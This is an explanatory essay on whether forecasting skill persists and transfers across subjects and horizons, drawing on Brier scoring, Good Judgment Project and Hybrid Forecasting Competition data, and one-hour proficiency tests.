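# Does forecasting skill transfer across subjects and time horizons?

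## What would it mean for forecasting skill to transfer?

In a forecasting tournament, people state how likely future events are, and organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known. The best known is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, or ACE, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its questions covered world politics, economics and security. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, built much of its success on finding unusually accurate individuals. It called the top 2% of its forecasters in each yearly season "superforecasters".

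A record like theirs depends on questions that resolve quickly, meaning that their outcomes become known soon enough to score the forecasts. ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standard way to find talent, which is to recruit thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

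Researchers then ask the same people about a far more distant future. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the superforecasters on its standing AI panel whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance and, supposing it happens, put the midpoint of its timing at 2047. The panel's superforecasters had earned that label in geopolitical tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Nobody can score the 2047 forecast for decades, so anyone who wants to use it has to decide how much weight a good record on near-term politics deserves on long-range questions about AI.

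### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. Many old predictions are imprecise, give no probability, or both. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed historical long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found claims such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without an agreed meaning for "reliable", no one can judge whether that prediction came true. Even the forecasts that could be checked rarely included a degree of confidence, but a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%.

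The usual measure of accuracy comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *x*)²

A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles each score on a yes-or-no question and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use. Atanasov and Himmelstein use the larger scale, on which a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

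Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the squared gap between forecast and outcome has that property. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and states *f*, she should expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Her choice of *f* doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when she states what she believes. Someone who believes 70% and rounds it up to 100% should expect a worse score, 0.30 instead of 0.21.

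A good score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, and discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. But she would have no discrimination, and her forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She would score 0.21 (0.42 on Brier's scale). The ten real forecasts that Brier printed scored better, at 0.095, because they were higher when rain was coming.

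Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a standard formula that splits any average Brier score along these lines:

Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − discrimination

Here *b* is the base rate, or how often the kind of event being forecast happens. The other two terms come from grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of events in it. Discrimination, often called "resolution", is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. The forecaster who always says 30% has zero for both, leaving 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Tetlock and colleagues also report "refinement", which is *b*(1 − *b*) minus discrimination, so a lower figure is better.

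### Accuracy against the world, skill against other people

The middle term of that formula depends only on the questions, not the forecaster, so a raw Brier score means little to anyone who does not know the questions.

Tetlock and colleagues, for example, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, and whether particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. A person who answered 0% to everything would have scored about 0.12 on the nuclear questions and 0.23 on the border questions without knowing anything about either subject. A person who answered every question with the true base rate for its set would have scored about 0.10 and 0.17.

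Simple baselines are mechanical forecasts, such as "nothing changes", the base rate, or a continuation of the current trend. Comparing forecasters with these baselines helps avoid mistaking easy questions for skill. A Brier score of 0.11 on the nuclear questions is much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but slightly worse than the score from forecasting the base rate. (The base rate is a demanding comparison here because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often such events would happen over the following 25 years.) Muehlhauser similarly notes that people who forecast sports or weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements or rare disasters simply because they picked easier subjects.

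Forecasting skill is the stable part of a person's accuracy relative to others on the same questions, as distinct from luck. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the usual way to measure it. For each question, the average Brier score of everyone who answered is subtracted from the forecaster's own score, and the difference is divided by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of those scores. The average over many questions shows how many SDs better or worse than the crowd the person is. Karvetski and colleagues also compare each forecast with the median of the 11 that other people had entered just before it, so that both sides had roughly the same news available.

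A forecaster's absolute accuracy can fall while her skill relative to others stays the same. Suppose that on questions six months out, the crowd's average error is 0.20 with an SD of 0.05, and one forecaster's is 0.10, which is 2 SD better than average. On questions twenty years out, the crowd's average error is 0.30 with the same SD, and hers is 0.20. Her error has doubled, but she is still 2 SD better than average. A finding that accuracy declines with horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns) therefore does not show whether the best short-range forecasters remain the best at longer range.

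A forecaster's lead over her peers can also carry over to new questions and still be of little use. If always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.17 on those twenty-year questions, then our forecaster, though still 2 SD ahead of her peers, did worse than a rule anyone could apply in a minute. So before relying on her, we need to compare her with both other people and a simple baseline.

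### Three different claims

When someone says that forecasting skill is real and general, they may be making any of three claims.

One meaning is persistence, where people who did well last year do well again this year on similar questions. For example, both years' questions might be about geopolitics and resolve within months. Organizers can test this just by running the tournament again.

Another kind of transfer is across subjects, where skill at forecasting elections and border disputes predicts skill at forecasting epidemics, interest rates or computer chips. Testing this requires a group of people who have answered enough questions in both areas, but it need not take long, since both sets of questions can be short-range.

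The remaining claim is that skill transfers to longer horizons, or to events much rarer than those in the forecaster's record. Anyone who quotes a superforecaster on 2047 relies on this claim, and it takes by far the longest to check. Muehlhauser notes that most Good Judgment Project forecasts covered events one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about horizons of ten years or more. He adds that a properly designed experiment on such horizons would take at least ten years to produce results.

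Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, because a forecaster's advantage can come from several habits whose importance varies by question. Good Judgment Project analysts commonly scored forecasts day by day and averaged the scores over the life of a question, so a person who read the news every morning and adjusted promptly scored well on the later days. Karvetski and colleagues found that the number of forecasts people made per question correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy over a season, on a measure that also gave credit for answering more questions. That diligence could carry over from questions about Ukraine to questions about inflation, but it helps much less when someone must give a single forecast for the middle of the century and never update it.

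Long-horizon forecasting also requires knowing how risk accumulates over time, which short questions barely test. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one such war in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add the yearly figures get 100%, and people who carry the yearly figure over unchanged stay at 1%. A forecaster could do very well on three-month questions for years without having to get this right. She would also get outcomes to learn from every few months, which nobody gets on a 25-year question.

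Forecasting skill may still carry over to long-range questions. A report from Rethink Priorities cites some evidence that skill generalizes across topics, and suggests that this might support a prior expectation that good short-term forecasters will also be good long-term ones, with adjustments for the longer horizon. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open how strong the link is, and therefore how much weight a short-term record should carry in judging someone's long-term forecasts.

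### How much of a record carries over

If the size of the link were known, the calculation would be short. Express the forecaster's edge on the scored questions in SDs above average, and do the same for her unknown edge on the target questions. Then:

expected edge on the target questions = *r* × edge on the scored questions

where *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two kinds of question, running from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). This is the ordinary statistical rule for predicting one score from another. An outstanding record is a mixture of ability that matters on the target questions, ability that does not, and good luck, and only the ability that matters there carries over. For that reason the best guess always lies closer to the average than the record does, unless *r* is exactly 1.

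If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster 2 standard deviations above average is in about the top 2%, near the superforecaster cutoff.

| Correlation between the two kinds of question | Her expected edge on the target questions | Chance that she beats the average forecaster there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.3 SD | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 SD | 66% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Researchers have found a correlation of about 0.65 between one tournament year and the next, and at that level her record is a strong reason to choose her. At 0.2, she is a somewhat better choice than a forecaster picked at random, and she will beat the average two times in three. At zero, her record is uninformative, and the best guess is that she will do as well as the typical participant.

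The rule assumes that the link is as strong among the best forecasters as among average ones. It also predicts only relative skill, so a forecaster expected to be 1.3 SD better than other people may still not beat the base rate.

Luck also makes *r* hard to measure. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and Ann says 10% while Bob says 30%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen and Ann scores better, 0.01 to Bob's 0.09. One time in ten it does happen and Bob scores better, 0.49 to Ann's 0.81, although Ann's forecast was exactly right. Luck on one set of questions is unrelated to luck on another, so forecasters' rankings on the two sets agree less than their underlying abilities do. Averaging over many questions cancels much of this luck. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of her single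 forecasts, but at 0.70 with her result over the whole season. They attribute the low ceiling on correlations with single forecasts to this sort of noise.

Statisticians have a formula for the effect. Call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and not luck, the reliability of those scores. Then:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

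If the tournament scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the long-range scores only 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.2. An observed correlation of 0.2 could therefore mean that the two abilities are weakly related, or that they are fairly strongly related but were measured with only a handful of questions. Long-range data sets tend to have few questions, and the 25-year nuclear set above had only five events. Rethink Priorities adds that even many long-range forecasts may share errors, as when the pandemic upset predictions made in 2015 on all sorts of subjects, so hundreds of questions can provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

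Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the true correlation. Schumacker, drawing on earlier work by Muchinsky, explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this corrected figure helps to tell whether a low correlation comes from poor measurement or a real lack of relation, but does not make the scores themselves more predictive. The corrected figure is therefore the one to use in judging whether two abilities are related. Someone deciding how far to trust one forecaster has only that forecaster's actual record, luck included, and should multiply it by the uncorrected figure, provided that figure comes from records of about the same length. A longer record contains proportionally less luck and justifies a larger multiplier.

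## Do the best forecasters stay the best?

The correlation *r* is easiest to measure between consecutive years of a tournament, because the questions are alike and many of the same people return. ACE met both conditions over four seasons of about nine months each. Its sponsor, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), chose the questions, and five university-based research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities.

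### The tournament and its top 2%

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people began the first year. Five in six of the recruits were men, three-quarters were US citizens, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so an "average" forecaster here means average among unusually educated volunteers.

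One typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. People answered whichever questions they liked and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. The project scored them on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score and showed the best scores on leaderboards. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

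Scores on single questions were noisy even for good forecasters. In September 2011, the project's forecasters began estimating the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best performers started near 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

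After the first year, the project put the top five people from each of its 12 experimental conditions into five teams of 12 "superforecasters". *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports that a forecaster qualified by answering at least 45 questions and scoring in the top 2% of her condition. If she declined, the invitation passed to the next person on the list. The 2% cutoff is only a convention. A reviewer of Tetlock's book, quoted in *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, objected that two percent of forecasters are always in the top two percent, and that he had seen no evidence of a natural break between them and everyone else. He was right about that, but forecasters near the top can still stay there even if no such break exists.

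### From one year to the next

If luck had put the 60 on top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, a pattern called regression to the mean. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that some experts they consulted informally expected the "supers" to fall back because they had been lucky, while others expected their intelligence and past performance to keep their scores high. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back at all.

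That result is less informative than it looks, because the project changed the winners' working conditions when it gave them the title. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides a cleaner test of persistence. It excluded the elite teams and followed 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years, on 199 questions. The researchers scored everyone relative to others on the same questions and found a Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability, of 0.88, which means luck accounts for only about 12% of the variation in people's two-year averages.

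The same researchers ranked everyone after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 each. They then compared the best 100 with the worst 100 on the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the whole two years, by 0.54 SD on average. The SD here is the spread of scores on a single question, where luck has a large effect. People's two-year averages differed much less, with an SD of 0.29, so the gap between the groups was nearly twice the typical spread between forecasters.

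Some of this consistency came from the project's own experiments, which randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. People whose condition continued into the second year stayed in it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with team membership and 0.17 with training. Squaring and adding these correlations suggests that the two treatments account for about an eighth of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and that most of the consistency comes from the forecasters themselves.

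According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters comes from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. The book also reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

These two figures don't fit together well. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. So either scores at the very top are far steadier than scores elsewhere, or something was helping the superforecasters stay there.

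Other measurements of the usual year-to-year correlation are lower than 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. With these correlations, the carry-over rule predicts that a forecaster 2 SD above average in one year will be 0.7 to 0.9 SD above average in the next, compared with 1.3 SD at 0.65.

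Part of the difference arises because the leaderboard filled in an average score for every question a person skipped, which Horowitz and colleagues call a noisier measure of skill. The ranks also come from a comparison, described in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), that concentrated on people outside the top 2% because those people tended to stay in the same part of the tournament from season to season. Dropping the best performers narrows the range of scores and so lowers the correlation.

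The link was weaker still, at 0.25 and 0.18, among people who bet on outcomes in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues had expected this because a single large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses.

### What the elite teams added

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues compared the superforecasters in their second year with four groups of ordinary participants. The table gives average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made at different times while questions were open. It covers only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

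| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Regular teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The regular teams with training are the closest comparison group, since the superforecasters also worked in teams and had training. The superforecasters' error was more than a third lower than theirs in the first week and more than half lower in the last.

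This comparison removes the effects of training and ordinary teamwork, but it cannot separate the effects of superforecasters' earlier records, teammates, title and effort, all of which differed from those of regular team members. Superforecasters put in much more effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions on average, while regular team members made 1.6 forecasts per question and answered 61 questions.

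The project did not randomly choose which top scorers to promote, but its cut-off for promotion allows an approximation of a randomized test. Horowitz and colleagues compared people who barely qualified for an elite team with people who barely missed. The two groups had almost the same first-year accuracy, so a sudden jump in second-year accuracy at the cut-off should reflect the invitation rather than a difference in skill. They found a jump of 0.265 SD (standard error 0.035), measured on the same scale as the 0.54 gap above. This figure includes people who declined the invitation, so it probably understates the effect of joining.

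A jump of that size is enough to explain why the superforecasters' scores did not fall back. On a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% stands about 2.4 SD above the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, that forecaster should stand about 1.6 SD above it the following year, a fall of about 0.85 SD. Forecasters' averages have an SD of 0.29 on the scale Horowitz and colleagues used, so the expected fall is about 0.25, slightly less than the 0.265 improvement from the invitation. Adding the same boost to the bell-curve calculation also raises the expected share who stay in the top 2% from 27% to between 60% and 70%, close to the figure in Tetlock's book.

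These rough calculations combine figures from different subsets of the project's data. They suggest that the superforecasters slipped about as much as a correlation of 0.65 would predict, and that their new surroundings made up for the loss. Anyone who attributes their unbroken record to individual talent alone will overestimate how durable that talent is.

The project's researchers reached a compatible view in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Superforecasters had gone two years in a row without regressing to the mean, and the researchers described them as "partly discovered and partly created". They attributed the superforecasters' performance to their abilities and thinking styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and enriched environment.

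The comparison at the cut-off does not show why an invitation helped. Teammates may have shared better information or argued more usefully, and the title "superforecaster" may have motivated people. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues planned experiments to test how well superforecasters would have done without the title, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done if someone had told them they were "late bloomers".

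In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared elite forecasters who worked in teams with elite forecasters who traded individually in a prediction market. The two groups were about equally accurate, and each beat a crowd of ordinary participants about three times its size that used the same method. The elite forecasters' advantage that season therefore did not depend on working in a team. But the elite traders still had a record of success and the motivation of having been chosen, so the result does not isolate skill either.

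Atanasov and colleagues also found that people who had earned elite status as market traders did as well in a later probability-forecasting season as people who had earned it by stating probabilities. The researchers had expected the traders to do worse. Market earnings persisted only weakly among ordinary traders, so the elite setting may have lifted both groups to a similar level.

### A second tournament

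IARPA ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018 and 2019, this time to find good ways of combining human judgment with machine models. It randomly assigned forecasters to three research groups. One group, SAGE, signed up 1,939 volunteers for the first season and gave them psychological tests, but only 559 made any forecasts. Its researchers analysed the 326 who made at least five. These forecasters worked on 188 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for 68 days on average.

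Atanasov and Himmelstein, who both belonged to the SAGE team, report a correlation of 0.36 between the volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve and their accuracy on the other 94. The volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, about seven in each half, so luck could have affected their scores a lot.

For the second season, the group paid 547 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each answered about 55 of the 398 questions, and the correlation between halves rose to 0.54. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree, which the Good Judgment Project had required of everyone, so persistent skill is not limited to highly educated enthusiasts. These correlations cover active participants generally, so they do not depend on promoting the winners to elite teams.

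The SAGE researchers also found that a volunteer's track record predicted accuracy better than psychological tests and demographics once 20 questions had resolved. In the first season, they re-estimated each volunteer's skill after every 10 resolved questions, up to 80, and used the estimates to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

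At that early stage, however, the number of forecasts a person had made was the most useful part of the record. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after more than 40 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and a typical volunteer had answered only some of the questions. With 80 resolved, the models explained between 34% and 57% of the differences between forecasters, depending on how they estimated skill. The best of them allowed for the timing of each forecast and gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from poor ones. In the second season, when payment had evened out people's effort, past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as 20 questions had resolved.

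### How long a record needs to be

The strongest link between people's accuracy on some questions and their accuracy on others comes from Atanasov and Himmelstein's own analysis of the Good Judgment Project. For 515 people who forecast alone, they split each person's questions at random into two sets of about 21. Accuracy on one set correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other.

A standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, turns this into an estimate for records of other lengths. If two sets of 21 or so questions correlate at 0.74, then two sets of *n* questions should correlate at about

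*n* / (*n* + 7.6)

That gives 0.40 for 5 questions, 0.57 for 10, 0.72 for 20, 0.87 for 50 and 0.93 for 100. Most of the gain comes in the first few dozen questions. A brilliant record on five questions is weak evidence of skill, and going from 50 questions to 100 makes the ranking of forecasters only modestly more certain.

These figures overstate how well past performance predicts next year's, because a random split draws both sets from the same months. Someone who was enthusiastic or had plenty of free time during those months would do well on both. Between seasons, people lose interest, change jobs or find new ways of working. The correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 between one season and the next reflect these changes, which even a very long record can't rule out.

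Habits appear to be steadier than accuracy. In the same split of questions, the number of times people revised their forecasts on each question correlated at 0.98 between the two sets, and people who revised more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. So a willingness to keep checking the news is part of what persists from year to year. Discrimination on one set of questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most participants were fairly well calibrated, and the best forecasters stood out mainly through discrimination.

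Psychological tests are a weak substitute for a forecasting record, but organizers can use them before any questions resolve. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, a combined score on several reasoning tests correlated at 0.27 with accuracy. The tests may also become less useful as people gain experience. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a way to shorten the testing by choosing each person's next test based on their earlier results.

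## Does skill on one subject predict skill on another?

The correlations between seasons compare a forecaster's results on two mixed sets of questions, each with elections, wars, debt ratings and treaties from around the world. She could earn a steady score on such mixtures by being somewhat better than average at everything, or by being excellent on East Asia and ordinary on everything else, provided each season had about the same number of East Asian questions. The year-to-year figures would look alike in both cases, but the specialist's record would be a poor reason to consult her about inflation or an epidemic.

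### Sorting the tournament's questions

The most direct test uses the 743 people who forecast in both of ACE's first two years. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the 199 questions by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), by how long they stayed open, and by answer format. Most had a yes-or-no answer. Others had several possible outcomes, such as the candidates in Taiwan's 2012 presidential election, or a series of date ranges. A few required two forecasts, such as the chance that North Korea would test a nuclear device if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and the chance if the committee did not.

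The researchers measured each person's accuracy on each group of questions, then correlated accuracy across groups. The correlations were positive for all three ways of grouping the questions. For example, people who did well on yes-or-no questions tended to do well on questions with several possible outcomes.

They then ran factor analyses, which estimate how many underlying traits are needed to produce a given set of correlations. Each time, a single factor captured "a large proportion of the variance", so one general ability plus noise was enough to describe the correlations.

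The article gives no figures for the correlations or for the share of variance, and "a large proportion" is compatible with fairly weak links. Suppose there are *k* groups of questions and every pair of groups correlates at *ρ*. In the simplest version of the technique, known as principal components, the leading factor then captures this share of the variance:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

With three groups, a factor captures 33% of the variance if the groups are unrelated, 47% if *ρ* is 0.2 and 67% if *ρ* is 0.5. So a factor could capture nearly half the variance even if skill on one group of questions only weakly predicted skill on another.

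The random split of questions described earlier gives a rough idea of how strongly skill in different regions must be linked. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, scores on two sets of *n* questions correlate at about *n* / (*n* + 7.6), so scores on two single questions correlate at about 0.12 on average. Suppose that skill in one region did not carry over to any other, and that people spread their answers evenly over ten regions. Only one pair of questions in ten would share a region, and those pairs would have to correlate at about 1.2 to produce an average of 0.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. With five regions they would have to correlate at about 0.6, which is hard to believe because luck has such a large effect on single questions. So a good deal of the persistent skill in the tournament must have applied across regions.

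Much of that general skill may be effort. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that how often people revised their forecasts correlated with accuracy at 0.49, more strongly than anything else they measured. Combined scores for intelligence and for political knowledge each correlated at only 0.22. A person who checks the news daily does so for both Greece and Syria, which alone would make her scores on the two regions correlate. Teams and training would have a similar effect, since a good team helps on most questions. When the researchers looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the benefit of frequent revision disappeared, as one would expect, but the other predictors remained strong.

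The analysis also covers a narrower range than the word "subject" suggests. Nearly all of IARPA's questions concerned politics, security or economics. A few covered other topics, such as whether China would have a significant outbreak of bird flu in 2012, but the researchers compared accuracy across parts of the world, rather than between topics such as disease and diplomacy. The time horizons were limited too, since even the "long" questions stayed open for not much more than a year.

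### Puzzles with correct answers

Superforecasters might also be better than other people at reasoning problems unrelated to current events. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested this with two online surveys six months apart. They compared superforecasters (173 in one survey and 67 in the other) with regular forecasters from the same tournaments (75 and 90) and with University of Pennsylvania undergraduates (92 and 186).

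Some tasks asked people to put numbers on probability words. People read, for example, that China was "likely" to take over a disputed shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014, then gave their best numerical reading of "likely" and the lowest and highest plausible readings. The researchers treated narrow ranges as a sign of consistency. They also measured the gap between each person's numbers for "almost impossible" and "almost certain", on the theory that good judges make sharper distinctions.

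Other tasks tested coherence, meaning whether people follow the rules of probability. In one problem, 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has just under an 8% chance of having cancer. The table shows how many people correctly answered this problem and three others.

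| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breast cancer after a positive test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a medical test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every kind of task, but not all of them reasoned better than other participants. On the probability problems, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were generally as far off as other people who got it wrong. The group did better because more of its members knew the relevant rule or thought to apply it.

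The different abilities were only weakly related, with correlations between consistency, coherence and the gap measure ranging from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaging 0.20. When the researchers combined all the measures into one score per person, it correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84 (0.82 in the paper's discussion). The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had thought.

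The corrected figures are probably too high. The size of the correction implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how well the measures agree. Measures can disagree because they are noisy or because they capture different abilities, but the correction treats all disagreement as noise. It therefore assumes much of what the study was trying to find out. The uncorrected 0.46 and 0.60 are safer, though they come from comparing groups that differed in many ways. The superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters in this study had worked alone and received no training in probability, so training may explain some of the gap on the cancer problem.

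None of these tasks required anyone to forecast an unfamiliar subject, so the study is indirect evidence about transfer. It suggests that superforecasters have some general reasoning skills they could apply to any topic, but it doesn't show how much those skills would help on a topic they know little about.

### A one-hour test

A test that could identify good forecasters without a tournament would have to measure a general ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test that mixes reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. It reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events (a correlation of 0.87). Telling the Future, a newsletter by a former Good Judgment Project forecaster, gives lower figures for the same research: more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the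 reasoning tasks alone. Both are far above the 14% that psychological tests and demographics explained among the SAGE volunteers.

The events varied in topic but were very similar in form. According to *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, 1,194 people in the main study forecast 36 quantities in areas such as economics, politics and popular entertainment. All were time series, meaning figures that someone publishes regularly. One question, in Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, was about the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble on 31 May 2024. Another, in Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, was about the annual change in US food prices that month.

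The forecasting horizons were also short. Only a month separated the first and last waves of the study, and Telling the Future notes that users of the test must wait a month or more for its questions to resolve. On questions like these, a person who starts from the latest figure and looks at how much it usually moves will do well whether the figure is a currency or a food price. That skill carries over between topics, but it is less clear that it is the skill needed to judge whether a government will fall.

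The answer format greatly affected how well people's accuracy in some surveys predicted their accuracy in others. In one format, people gave five numbers: one the outcome had a 5% chance of falling at or below, one it had a 25% chance of falling at or below, and so on up to 95%. In the other, they divided 100% among ranges of outcomes, which is closer to how tournaments work. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variance in accuracy in the first and last surveys for the five-number format, but only 17% for the probability format.

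The researchers conclude that the five-number format is more reliable than the probability format, and they use simulated data to show why. Under the probability format, good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores when the outcome lands in the expected range. When it lands far from that range, a poor forecaster who put all their probability on an unlikely range can get a perfect score.

But some participants in the five-number format also misunderstood the task, entering their numbers in reverse order or in a sequence that rose and then fell like a bell curve. Someone who makes that mistake will score badly on both roubles and food prices. Such mistakes make accuracy look consistent across topics and raise the share of variance that a test can explain, but they don't help identify the best of the competent forecasters. Zhu and colleagues also found that people who had done well in the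 middle surveys later had similarly high accuracy, while the accuracy of the rest varied much more. Telling the Future concludes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying elite ones.

Most of the reasoning measures were also more informative about people below the average than above it. In the main study, a combined score on 20 measures correlated at about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy, compared with 0.22 for intelligence tests in the Good Judgment Project. One likely reason for the gap is that the project admitted only people with degrees, while the newer study recruited online from a much more varied population, which included more weak forecasters. One of the most useful measures was a short task on "denominator neglect", the tendency to think that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10. In a pilot study of 146 people, that task alone had a correlation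 above 0.5 with accuracy.

The statistical models behind these results also give each person a single ability score by design, so a good fit doesn't prove that forecasting is one ability. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* calls the assumption of a single ability "surely incorrect" but convenient, since the aim was to predict accuracy with one number.

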